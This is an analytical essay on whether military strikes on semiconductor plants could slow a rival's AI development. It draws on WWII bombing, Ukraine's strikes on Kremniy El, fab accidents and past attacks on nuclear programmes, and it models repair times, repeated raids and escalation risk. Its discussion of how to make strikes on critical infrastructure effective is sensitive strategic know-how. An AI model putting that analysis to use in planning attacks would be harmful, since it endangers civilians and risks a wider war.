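Chip plants resemble synthetic oil plants in that nobody can divide a leading-edge process among small workshops. But an army burns its fuel and immediately needs more, whereas AI chips keep working for years, so a halt in chip production would be more like a shortage of bearings.

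The survey also describes a single American raid on a complex chemical works, the synthetic rubber plant at Hüls. The raid, in June 1943, closed the plant for a month. The plant needed three months to get back to 72% of its output and seven to recover completely. In the summer of 1944, it lost much of its production again because the oil plants that supplied its gas had stopped working.

The longer a factory takes to repair, the less often an attacker has to return. A factory that needs D months to recover and is attacked every I months can run for at most a fraction 1 − D/I of the time. To keep a plant shut for three years, an attacker would need about 110 attacks if repairs took ten days, 12 if they took three months, and one if they took three years. A single preventive strike on a chip plant is therefore useful only if repairs take years.

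Ukrainian industry has been having an experience similar to Leuna's. Culverwell (2026), in *Reporter's notebook*, describes workers at a coal-fired power station who spend the winter repairing damage, running to shelters when the siren sounds, and then repairing the new damage. UA.NEWS's *After 27 missile strikes, Metinvest is preparing to resume operations* reports that Russia fired 27 ballistic missiles at two steel mills in three months, about one a week for each mill. Their owner, Metinvest, says it cannot yet return them to normal operation but still expects to restore their full capacity.

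### Russian chip plants

Ukraine's strikes on Russian semiconductor plants are the most direct evidence of what happens when a state attacks a chip plant. Its main target has been Kremniy El in Bryansk, which had been the Russian defence ministry's second-largest supplier of microelectronics. Tsybulska (2026), in *Ukraine used Storm Shadow to strike Russia's most irreplaceable weapons factory*, writes that the plant made chips on a 500-nanometre process, which was current in the mid-1990s. Such chips are good enough for missiles and air defence systems, whose makers care more about reliability than computing power.

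Ukraine has attacked the plant at least seven times since 2022. Tsybulska says the first six attacks did no critical damage. The attack on 10 March 2026 hit the main production building and started a fire that covered about 1,400 square metres. Officials counted seven people dead and 42 wounded.

Everyone who has published an assessment of the damage to the Kremniy El plant agrees that it was severe, but not all of the assessments are independent. Ukraine's General Staff, which is not neutral, estimated that the plant would be out of action for at least six months. CyberBoroshno, a group of Ukrainian volunteers who analyse satellite images, counted five hits on the building and thought it unlikely that Russia could restore the workshop without rebuilding it completely. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Missile Strike Destroys Main Production Facility at Kremniy El Plant* (2026) and UNITED24 Media (2026)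 both rely on CyberBoroshno's analysis. A separate report, NV's *OSINT analysts report seven Storm Shadow hits on Bryansk plant*, gives seven hits.

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that Russia would probably have to take the plant out of service. Charter 97 (2026), a Belarusian news site, shows that the institute's account also relied on Ukraine's General Staff, a Ukrainian drone unit and CyberBoroshno. So several organisations are closer to repeating one reading of the same images than to making separate findings. The images are still better evidence than an army's claims about its own success.

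Russian officials said little that would help settle the question. The regional governor reported the casualties and warned residents about smoke but did not mention the plant. The Institute for the Study of War's *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, March 11, 2026* (2026) notes that the Kremlin tried to play down the strike, which angered pro-war Russian bloggers. Their anger is perhaps the closest thing to Russian confirmation, though they may have known no more than anyone else.

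Estimates of the repair time vary more than estimates of the damage. The Ukrainian outlet Defence Express expects repairs to take years, because Russia would have to find new cleanroom equipment and train new staff. Tsybulska, who runs a Ukrainian NGO, argues in an opinion piece that sanctions prevent Russia from buying the equipment and that Russia cannot make its own. Her claim that the equipment is impossible to obtain is too strong, since Russia already smuggles in many of the chips it needs and could presumably smuggle in some machines.

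In April, ATESH, an underground movement that works for Ukraine inside Russia, said its agents had found production still halted and repairs under way, according to Ukrinform's *Russian plant 'Kremniy El' still not resumed production after strike*. UNN's *After the strike on "Kremniy El" in Bryansk* (2026) adds ATESH's claim that Russia was covering up traces of the hits and hurrying to get the plant working. The General Staff announced another drone attack on Kremniy El on 7 July, but Terajima could not verify it (*2 defense industry enterprises hit in Russia's Bryansk Oblast*). If the attack happened, Ukraine presumably thought the plant was still producing something or soon would be, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the March strike had shut it permanently.

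Nobody appears to have reported since then that the damaged building is making chips again. The General Staff's six-month minimum ended in September, so that estimate may well have been right. But the lack of reports is weak evidence, because Russia would have good reason to hide a restart to avoid another attack.

We can learn even less from the strike on Voronezh. On 22 June 2026 Ukraine hit a site that the Voronezh Semiconductor Devices Plant shares with a related company, VZPP-Mikron. The Insider reports that witnesses filmed a fire there, while the governor said only that air defences had destroyed several targets over the city. Kommersant's *Приключения «Кубика»* (2026) later quoted an industry expert who listed VZPP-Mikron among Russia's existing makers of power electronics (the components that control large currents). She may have meant that the company was still producing, or only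 that it was in that business.

The loss of Kremniy El has not stopped Russia from making missiles. Russia had stocks of components, and Tsybulska expects Mikron, a larger chipmaker near Moscow, to take over some of the work, although it specialises in different products. She thinks the shortage will grow gradually. So far this looks more like Schweinfurt than the oil campaign, although Kremniy El is much harder to repair.

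Ukraine's experience is hard to apply to a leading-edge plant. Such a plant has far more complicated equipment, so similar damage should take longer to repair, but its owner may also have much more money and better access to suppliers. Ukraine was also already at war with Russia and could attack again whenever it liked. A state attempting one limited strike in peacetime could not count on being able to do that.

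### Fires, earthquakes and power cuts

Accidents show how quickly modern chip plants recover when they have money and willing suppliers. In March 2021 a fire broke out at a Renesas car-chip plant in Naka, Japan. The fire burned about 600 square metres, less than 5% of the cleanroom on its floor, but Renesas had to clean soot out of the rest and replace about two dozen machines. The world was already short of car chips, so suppliers and carmakers rushed to help. Renesas restarted production four weeks after the fire and reached its old capacity after 14 weeks.

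The same plant suffered a worse disruption ten years earlier, when the earthquake of March 2011 stopped all production for nearly three months. Supplies did not return to normal until about the end of September, even though as many as 2,500 people a day worked on the repairs.

| Accident | Time until some production resumed | Time until full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan earthquake, TSMC, April 2024 | Hours | 3 days for the machines |
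| Winter power cut, Samsung, Texas, February 2021 | Some weeks | About 6 weeks |
| Fire, Renesas, Naka, March 2021 | 4 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Earthquake, Renesas, Naka, March 2011 | About 12 weeks | Over 6 months |

Taiwan's strongest earthquake in 25 years struck in April 2024, yet TSMC had more than 70% of its machines working again within ten hours, and none of its EUV machines were damaged. The company put its loss at about NT$3 billion ($92 million) after insurance. A weaker earthquake in January 2025 cost it more, about NT$5.3 billion, because the earthquake struck closer to some of TSMC's most important plants and ruined many wafers. Both losses were tiny for a company of TSMC's size.

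But TSMC designs its plants to withstand earthquakes, and nobody designs one to withstand bombing. The power cut in Texas is a better guide to how fragile the process is. It did little physical damage to Samsung's plant, yet production took about six weeks to return to normal, and the company said the shutdown had affected some 71,000 wafers. Each wafer takes months to process, so a plant that loses all its unfinished wafers will not ship new chips until months after its machines restart.

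The accidents also seem to reverse the survey's finding in Germany, where machine tools often survived in wrecked buildings. Renesas kept its building but had to replace machines and clean the air around them before it could make anything. A bombed chip plant would probably also have to repair its building before it could use any surviving machines, because a lithography machine, unlike a lathe, can't work under a roof with a hole in it.

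Some plants do not recover soon enough to be useful. In October 2020, a fire burned for about three days at an Asahi Kasei plant in Japan that made chips for audio equipment and cars. The company turned to other manufacturers instead of waiting for repairs, which was possible because the plant used an older process that several other companies could match. TSMC's customers would have far fewer alternative manufacturers.

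Damage on the scale of the Naka fire would hardly hold back a rival's AI. At the growth rate in the last section, a country that lost three months of new chips would, a year after the strike, still have about 90% of the compute it had expected, provided its plants returned to their planned output. To hold the rival back, an attacker would need to do much more damage than any of the accidents in the table did.

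### Replacing a plant

If the plant can't be repaired, the owner has to rebuild it. TSMC took about three and a half years from starting construction on its first Arizona plant to producing chips there in volume. It took about two years and eight months in Kumamoto, Japan, where the plant uses an older process and builders worked around the clock. These times are better guides to rebuilding than the five to seven years C.C. Wei gave, because his figure includes developing a new process, and TSMC would already know how to run the process used in the destroyed plant.

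Both plants had the advantage of peace and needed relatively few of the machines that are hardest to get. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in total in 2024, and TSMC has said that it owns more than half of those in use worldwide. If an attack on Taiwan destroyed 150 EUV machines and ASML could build 50 a year, replacing them would take three years even if every other customer gave up its place in the queue. Those customers would be reluctant to do that, because they would be the world's only remaining source of leading-edge chips.

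Governments could rebuild faster by paying whatever it cost, as Germany tried to do with its bearing production. They could buy machines from owners with less urgent uses, and Samsung and Intel could make some chips for TSMC's customers, though designers would need a year or more to adapt them. But money would not quickly replace TSMC's engineers. If many of them died or could not leave Taiwan, a fully equipped new plant might still take years to produce many working chips.

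An attack that destroyed Taiwan's leading-edge plants would probably reduce the supply of new AI chips for at least three years. The attacker might not need to strike again, which would make the attack more effective than the Allied bombing of Schweinfurt's ball-bearing plants would suggest. But the attacker could not stop its victims from rebuilding in Arizona or Japan without also attacking the United States or Japan.

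A country whose suppliers refuse to help would take much longer to restore a bombed plant. Russia is a mild example, because the project in question has not been bombed. In 2024 its largest microelectronics group, Element, planned to start making power components at Mikron by the end of 2026. Kommersant reports a possible one-year delay and quotes the same industry expert, who thinks late equipment deliveries may be one reason. CNews' *Запуск производства силовой электроники отложили до 2029 года. Требуется «полная пересборка проекта»* (2026) reports a three-year delay, after an audit led the state-controlled bank Sberbank to demand a complete overhaul. New managers and doubts about demand also contributed, so sanctions do not explain the whole delay. Still, on that schedule Russia will have needed about five years to start making fairly simple components in an existing plant.

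China would do better than Russia, but it would face the same obstacle. SMIC makes its best chips with ASML's older deep-ultraviolet lithography machines. The Dutch government now restricts exports of the better models to China, and it would be very unlikely to relax those rules after an American attack meant to slow Chinese AI. Chinese companies are developing their own machines but had not matched ASML's when the restrictions began.

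China has been preparing to lose access to foreign chipmaking equipment. Its chipmakers bought record quantities before export restrictions took full effect, and any machines or spare parts in storage would be very valuable after a strike. SMIC also has plants in several cities, and Huawei is reportedly backing others in Shenzhen. If China could move equipment from plants that make ordinary chips, it might restore some AI chip production within months, much as Germany restored its bearing production in the Second World War with machines from damaged factories. This would cause a shortage of chips for cars and household goods, which the government would probably accept.

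An American planner could not know in advance whether SMIC would need months or years to reopen its plants. If it needed only months, the United States would have to attack the Chinese mainland repeatedly to keep them shut, as the Allies did at Leuna. One strike might be enough if repairs took years, but China would have all that time to retaliate.

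## What strikes on nuclear programmes achieved

Several states have bombed nuclear facilities to keep an enemy from getting nuclear weapons, which is the closest historical precedent for bombing a chip plant to prevent superintelligence. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen such attacks since 1941 on countries without nuclear weapons in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which predates the strikes on Iran. Most of the attacks happened during wars that began for other reasons.

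### Heavy water in Norway, 1942–44

German physicists wanted heavy water, a rare form of water that helps keep a chain reaction going in a reactor fuelled with natural uranium. The only large supplier in Europe was the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway. Norwegian engineers who had worked there told the British that Germany had ordered the plant to raise its output. The British knew much less about how far the German bomb project had got.

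The Allies needed four attempts over 15 months to stop Germany getting heavy water from a plant in Norway. In November 1942 gliders carrying British commandos crashed, and the Germans executed the survivors. A small Norwegian team got into the plant in February 1943 and blew up the equipment that made the heavy water, but the Germans had it running again within months. In November 1943 American aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs, which Fuhrmann says set production back by a few months. The bombs also killed about 20 Norwegian civilians. Germany then tried to ship its remaining heavy water home, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

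The campaign helped prevent German physicists from ever getting a reactor to work. But the German government had already decided in 1942 not to fund a bomb on an industrial scale, so the Allies had very little to stop. They learned this only when they reached the German laboratories near the end of the war. Retaliation was a minor worry, since both sides were already fighting a total war.

Vemork was more like a chip plant than any later target. The Allies could not easily find or reach the German nuclear project, so they attacked a supplier it could not replace.

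### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, which became known as Osirak. Israel had good reason to worry, since Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, said publicly that the purchase was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israel tried sabotage before bombing, much as Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to do with AI. In 1979 its agents damaged the reactor cores at a factory in the south of France, and they may also have murdered engineers who worked for Iraq.

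On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger of Osirak's two reactors in less than two minutes, before it had ever operated. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Many people regard Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor as the model of a successful preventive strike. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary in 1991, thanked the Israeli pilots for making the Gulf War easier. Those who hold this view argue that without the raid, Iraq might have had a nuclear bomb by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

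The political scientist Dan Reiter disputes this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. He first argues that the reactor could have made little plutonium. Even the most sophisticated bomb would have needed about 5 kilograms, and Iraq may not have been able to build one with so little.

| Whose estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
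| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

The American Congressional Research Service was more sceptical than any of these, and thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to make one bomb. All the estimates assume that nobody would have caught Iraq cheating, which Reiter considers implausible. French technicians were always at the reactor, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were to visit as often as every two weeks. To make enough plutonium for a single bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. They would also have needed extra fuel, which France could have refused to supply.

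Iraq then put far more people and money into getting a bomb. Saddam released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and told him to build a weapon in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while it worked on the bomb elsewhere. The policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes can create a false sense of security in this way.

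The best argument for the raid is that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which proved very difficult. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and planned to build 1,000. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995.

Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used newer Iraqi sources and concluded that both sides of the debate were partly right. She found that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route but also set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Within a decade Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a bomb. Reiter disagrees on one point, saying that Saddam had already ordered a weapon in December 1979. Braut-Hegghammer's version seems safer, because Reiter's source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom Saddam's son-in-law called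 a "professional liar".

Nobody can say how much of the growth was due to the raid. Iraq was also fighting a long war with Iran, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb. But it is hard to call the strike a success when Iraq was much closer to a weapon ten years later and outsiders could see much less of the work. During the 1991 Gulf War the United States bombed the nuclear sites it knew about, but there were others it had not discovered. Iraq gave up the programme only after it lost that war and had to let inspectors in.

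Israel suffered little for the raid. On 19 June 1981 the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter, said that Iraq was entitled to redress, and called on Israel to open its nuclear facilities to inspection. It imposed no sanctions, and Israel did not open its facilities. Iraq was too busy fighting Iran to retaliate. Libya hoped to bomb Israel's Dimona reactor in response, but Fuhrmann reports that neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union was interested in helping.

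### Syria, 2007

In early 2007 Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. They showed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help, of a type well suited to making plutonium. American agencies agreed that it was a reactor, but had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because they could not find a plant for extracting the plutonium.

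Israeli Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor in Syria. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but declined because he feared "severe blowback" if he bombed a sovereign country without warning or a public justification. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007. Syria then bulldozed what was left, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more.

As far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt the reactor. It did not retaliate either, and Fuhrmann notes that few leaders criticised Israel. Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, and Israel said nothing about the raid until 2018, so President Assad was under little pressure to respond.

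The strike on Syria's reactor is the clearest success among the precedents, and it depended on unusually favourable conditions. Syria had only one reactor, which was not yet running and had been built with foreign help, and civil war broke out there less than four years after the strike.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Iran's programme was much larger and spread over several sites. The attackers knew a lot about its uranium, since inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. According to the IAEA, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, a level with no obvious peaceful use. But the evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb was much weaker. Israel said it had found signs of secret work on weapon components, while American intelligence agencies and the IAEA held that Iran had ended its organised weapons programme in 2003.

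Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later. Their 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all the enrichment plants that inspectors knew well. Iran responded by firing more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, killing about 30 people. It also fired a smaller number at an American air base in Qatar, after giving warning.

Before the strikes, US intelligence agencies thought that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they raised the estimate to between nine months and a year, according to Mint's *US intelligence finds Iran’s nuclear weapon development timeline unchanged*, which draws on Reuters. This was more cautious than President Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities. A second and much longer war began on 28 February 2026, and two months into it the estimate had not changed. One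 reason, according to Israel National News' *US report*, is that the United States mostly attacked conventional forces and industry, while Israel attacked nuclear sites.

These estimates give the time Iran would need to build a bomb, counted from its decision to build one rather than from the date of the strikes. If they are right, the strikes lengthened that time by about six months. In the earlier model of a declining state, a six-month delay is worth about 5% as much as permanent prevention. A government might value the delay more if it could use the time to detect the effort and bomb again.

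The estimate changed so little because Iran apparently still has its uranium. Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the enrichment work that a weapon requires, and Iran's stock at that level would be enough for up to ten bombs. Nobody outside Iran knows exactly where it is. The IAEA thinks about half was in tunnels at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimates that 265 to 287 kilograms are there, with perhaps 80 more at Fordow and the rest at Natanz. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) says American agencies reportedly believe Iranian workers can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening. The uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so the workers could move it without heavy equipment.

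The bombing also left the attackers knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day and they have still not seen it. The IAEA said in a report of 13 November 2026 that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency could no longer rule out that Iran had diverted uranium to other uses. In September the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

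Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran’s nuclear program* (2026) reported that in early November the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. The offer suggests that the US government was not sure its strikes had destroyed everything.

Iran says that inspections cannot resume while Trump keeps threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. The United States, Britain, France and Germany say that inspectors face no technical obstacle to returning, while Russia and China side with Iran. Iran is also quickly building a large fortified complex inside a mountain at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz. Gulf News' *Iran’s mysterious underground complex* (2026) emphasizes that nobody has shown a link between this site and the uranium, and that the complex may be for missiles.

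The second war has hurt the attackers far more than the first did. Six months after it began, Iran was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and the war was depleting American weapons stocks, according to Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026). In July, American analysts judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

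Years before these wars, Braut-Hegghammer asked what a government would do with the time gained by attacking Iran. It could strike again, contain the country or overthrow its government. She thought all three had gone badly in Iraq, but containment worked better than she judged, since Iraq never restarted its nuclear programme after 1991. The United States and Israel have nonetheless ended up striking Iran again, and they no longer have the inspectors who would make containment work.

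### The United States and China, 1963–64

Governments have also abandoned plans to attack nuclear programmes. In the early 1960s President Kennedy was deeply worried that China would soon have a bomb. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the American debate from declassified records in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). Officials considered air strikes, sabotage by agents from Taiwan, and even tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would act against the Chinese programme or accept an American attack on it. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested.

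Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, made the most influential case for restraint. He argued that a few Chinese bombs would hardly change the balance of power, because China could not use them without inviting its own destruction. He also argued that an unprovoked attack would make the United States look like the aggressor, might lead China to retaliate elsewhere in Asia, and would only delay the programme, since China could rebuild.

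American planners were not sure they had found all of China's important nuclear sites, and they were right to doubt it. They expected China's first bomb to use plutonium. When China tested it on 16 October 1964, the fallout showed that it had used enriched uranium, which came from a plant the planners had not thought was ready.

A month before China's first nuclear test, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China go ahead than attack it without provocation. But they agreed to reconsider an attack if the United States and China were already fighting for another reason. A similar exception today would make an attack on chip plants much more likely during a war over Taiwan than in peacetime.

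The American decision not to strike China's nuclear programme in 1964 gives Gwern's argument a second case, alongside American restraint towards Stalin. Government analysts also reasoned as Fearon describes, looking closely at the weapon and concluding that they could live with it. But the United States was far stronger than China and expected to stay so, whereas people who predict a strike over superintelligence have in mind a state that fears losing its position for good.

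### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a small island in the Ussuri River, and dozens died. More clashes followed that summer. On 18 August a Soviet embassy official in Washington asked an American diplomat over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities.

The Soviet Union knew these facilities well, because its engineers had helped design several of them before relations broke down in 1960. China had since tested a hydrogen bomb, but it had few weapons and probably could not reach Moscow with them, so a disarming strike was easier at that point than it would be later.

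Historians disagree about whether the Soviet leaders meant to attack. They may have been bluffing to get China to negotiate, and if so, the bluff worked. Premier Zhou Enlai met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks began in October. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the danger was real. By his account, the defence minister wanted to use huge nuclear bombs, while a senior general, Nikolai Ogarkov, warned that a small strike would leave China able to respond and a large one might lead to a world war. Shevchenko's account is secondhand and should be treated with some caution.

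If the threat was real, the Soviet Union had several reasons not to carry it out. It could not be certain of destroying every Chinese weapon, and a single surviving weapon could have killed hundreds of thousands of people in a city such as Vladivostok. Even without nuclear weapons, China could have fought a long war on one of the world's longest borders. The Nixon administration also signalled that it did not want China crushed. In September a senior State Department official said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the fighting grew into a major war.

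The Soviet Union's decision not to attack China is the closest precedent for an American attack on SMIC, because China already had nuclear weapons. Its arsenal was small and primitive then, but China now has several hundred warheads and missiles that can reach the whole of the United States.

### The United States and North Korea, 1994

In May 1994 North Korea began to remove the spent fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, without letting inspectors establish how much plutonium it had already made. The fuel contained enough plutonium for about five bombs, and the CIA thought the country might already have one or two. The evidence was therefore much stronger than the evidence against Iraq in 1981.

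William Perry, the American defence secretary, had a plan drawn up to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon and was confident that the strike would destroy it without spreading radiation. He later said that the government had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme.

The government mainly feared that North Korea would respond with its conventional forces, which had thousands of guns near the border, many within range of Seoul. Military planners told President Clinton in May that the first three months of a war could kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean soldiers, not counting civilians. Reiter quotes the American commander in Korea, General Gary Luck, as saying that if the United States did to North Korea what Israel had done at Osirak, "they will be coming south". South Korea's president, whose country would have suffered most from a strike, also opposed one.

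Clinton chose to seek sanctions first and to send more troops in case the sanctions led to war. He was discussing the reinforcements with his advisers on 16 June when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il-sung would freeze the programme. An agreement in October shut the reactor down in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors less suited to making bombs.

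The freeze lasted until the end of 2002. North Korea cheated by working on uranium enrichment and tested its first bomb in 2006, so the agreement eventually failed. Still, it kept the reactor shut for eight years, far longer than the delay American intelligence attributes to the bombing of Iran. The possibility of a strike may have helped produce the agreement.

### What the dataset shows

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) examined every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that this was more likely if the two countries had fought each other before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies diverged. The link with past fighting is statistically significant but imprecise. Its coefficient is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, so the true effect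 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.7 times the estimate. Fox and colleagues later reproduced these numbers with the same data and code, but did not test whether other reasonable methods would change them.

More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. This seems to conflict with the American decision not to bomb North Korea in 1994, when fear of retaliation helped to prevent a strike. A likely explanation is that the dataset includes attacks that governments seriously considered as well as those they carried out, so the 1994 crisis belongs in it. The finding is therefore better evidence about when governments consider an attack than about when they carry one out.

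The patterns would make an American strike on China more likely than a Chinese strike on the United States, because China is the autocracy. The two countries fought each other in Korea, and their interests diverge widely. But the target countries in the study did not yet have nuclear weapons, so it gives little idea of how likely either strike is.

### How chip plants differ

Attackers have hit civilian nuclear facilities. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, which France had supplied for research under international safeguards, and Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian power station at Bushehr later that decade. Hardly anyone outside Iraq or Iran depended on either, whereas industries in many countries depend on TSMC and, to a lesser extent, on SMIC. A country that bombed their plants could therefore expect a much angrier response than Israel got. India gave up a plan to bomb Pakistan's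 enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation, as Fuhrmann reports, even though that plant made nothing that other countries needed.

The number of sites also matters. Iraq and Syria each had one critical facility, whereas Fuhrmann lists six in Iran that an attacker would probably have had to destroy. If each attack has a 90% chance of success, the chance of destroying all six is only 53%. Partial success would be more useful against chip plants. A single surviving enrichment plant can make enough uranium for a bomb, but an AI project may need hundreds of thousands of new chips, so destroying half of a rival's production would still set the project back.

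A country would find it harder to rebuild its chip plants in secret than Iraq did to rebuild its nuclear work, but it could hide its AI research. If China stopped publishing its models after a strike on SMIC, the United States would be in much the same position as the inspectors in Iran, with fewer plants to worry about but less knowledge of what its rival was doing.

Iran's enriched uranium also resembles AI chips that are already installed, since destroying the factory leaves its past output intact. Israel avoided this problem in Iraq and Syria by bombing reactors before they started operating. TSMC and SMIC have been making AI chips for years, so it is too late to do the same to them. A stock of chips is also more useful than a stock of uranium, because the chips are already running, while Iran would still have to enrich its uranium further and build a weapon.

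The last difference is that China, unlike Taiwan, has nuclear weapons. In Fuhrmann's survey, the only attack on the nuclear facilities of a nuclear-armed state came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona during a war and missed. Israel knew when it bombed Osirak that Iraq could not respond with anything comparable to nuclear weapons, an assurance the United States would not have if it bombed SMIC.

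## Whether a strike would lead to a wider war

An attack on a nuclear power's soil does not have to end in nuclear war. Russia is the only nuclear power whose chip plants an enemy is known to have bombed, and it did not respond with nuclear weapons. It also did not openly attack Britain, which supplies the type of missile that Ukraine used to hit the Kremniy El chip plant in March 2026. In May 2025, India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fired missiles and drones at each other for four days and then accepted a ceasefire.

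But Russia and Ukraine had already been fighting for years, and India and Pakistan had experience ending such crises. A strike on chip plants to stop superintelligence would start a conflict between the world's two strongest military powers, over something the attacker thought worth a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war over AGI among the events that could kill 100 million people or do comparable harm.

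### How a raid could grow

Governments often try to answer an attack in kind. If the United States bombed SMIC, the obvious equivalent would be the plants that make America's AI chips, nearly all of which are in Taiwan, within easy reach of Chinese missiles. Beijing might consider that a proportionate response, but Washington would not, because TSMC matters far more to American AI than SMIC does to Chinese AI. The conflict could therefore escalate quickly even if each government only meant to match the other's last attack.

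The victim also has to guess whether a missile strike on a factory is the whole attack or the start of a campaign against air bases and command posts. The attacker could announce that it wanted only the plants, as MIRI's draft treaty would require, but a government planning a larger attack would have good reason to say the same. The two leaders could telephone each other, but China suspended several military communication channels for more than a year after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022.

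Damage to warning and command systems could make a state more likely to misread an attack. Many of the radars, satellites and communication links that armed forces use in conventional fighting also serve their nuclear forces. The nuclear policy scholar James Acton described the danger in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). A state may attack these systems only to win a conventional battle, but its enemy can no longer tell whether nuclear missiles are coming and may conclude that they are. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and American officials told reporters they were concerned.

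Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems. They also worry that leaders under time pressure would rely too much on AI to interpret a flood of data. In November 2024 the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) calls that agreement modest in scope. The agreement does not stop either country from using AI to inform that decision.

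The attacker may also have to strike again before the victim can rebuild. The bombing of Leuna showed that the number of attacks needed to keep a plant shut depends on how long repairs take. The next table gives the total risk of general war from keeping a plant shut for three years, assuming each attack carries the same small chance of starting one.

| Time to repair the plant | Attacks needed | Total risk if each attack carries a 1% risk | Total risk if each attack carries a 3% risk |
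|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 3 months | 12 | 11% | 31% |
| 10 days | 110 | 67% | 96% |

In practice, the risk would not stay constant from one raid to the next. The victim might get used to the raids, as Russia seems to have done, or lose patience after the second. But a government that approved one raid because the risk looked small could easily end up committed to a dozen, since stopping would waste what the first had achieved.

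### American strikes on the Chinese mainland

Silence on both sides helped Syria not to retaliate in 2007, but nobody could keep quiet about an explosion in Shanghai.

Chinese state media have already responded angrily to discussion of such strikes. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a study that used "informed speculation" to work out how AGI might affect relations between the United States and China. CNAS (2026) assumed that AGI was imminent or already existed. According to the Global Times editorial *Military strikes on China's data centers*, the study discussed strikes on Chinese data centres as one of several "extreme measures". The editorial called the use of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and said that no country should be able to label chip plants, among other things, a strategic threat.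 It also reported that the study's lead author, Jacob Stokes, had conceded that such options would raise the danger of military escalation.

The editorial did not say what China would do after such a strike, but a government whose newspapers call it terrorism would find it hard not to respond.

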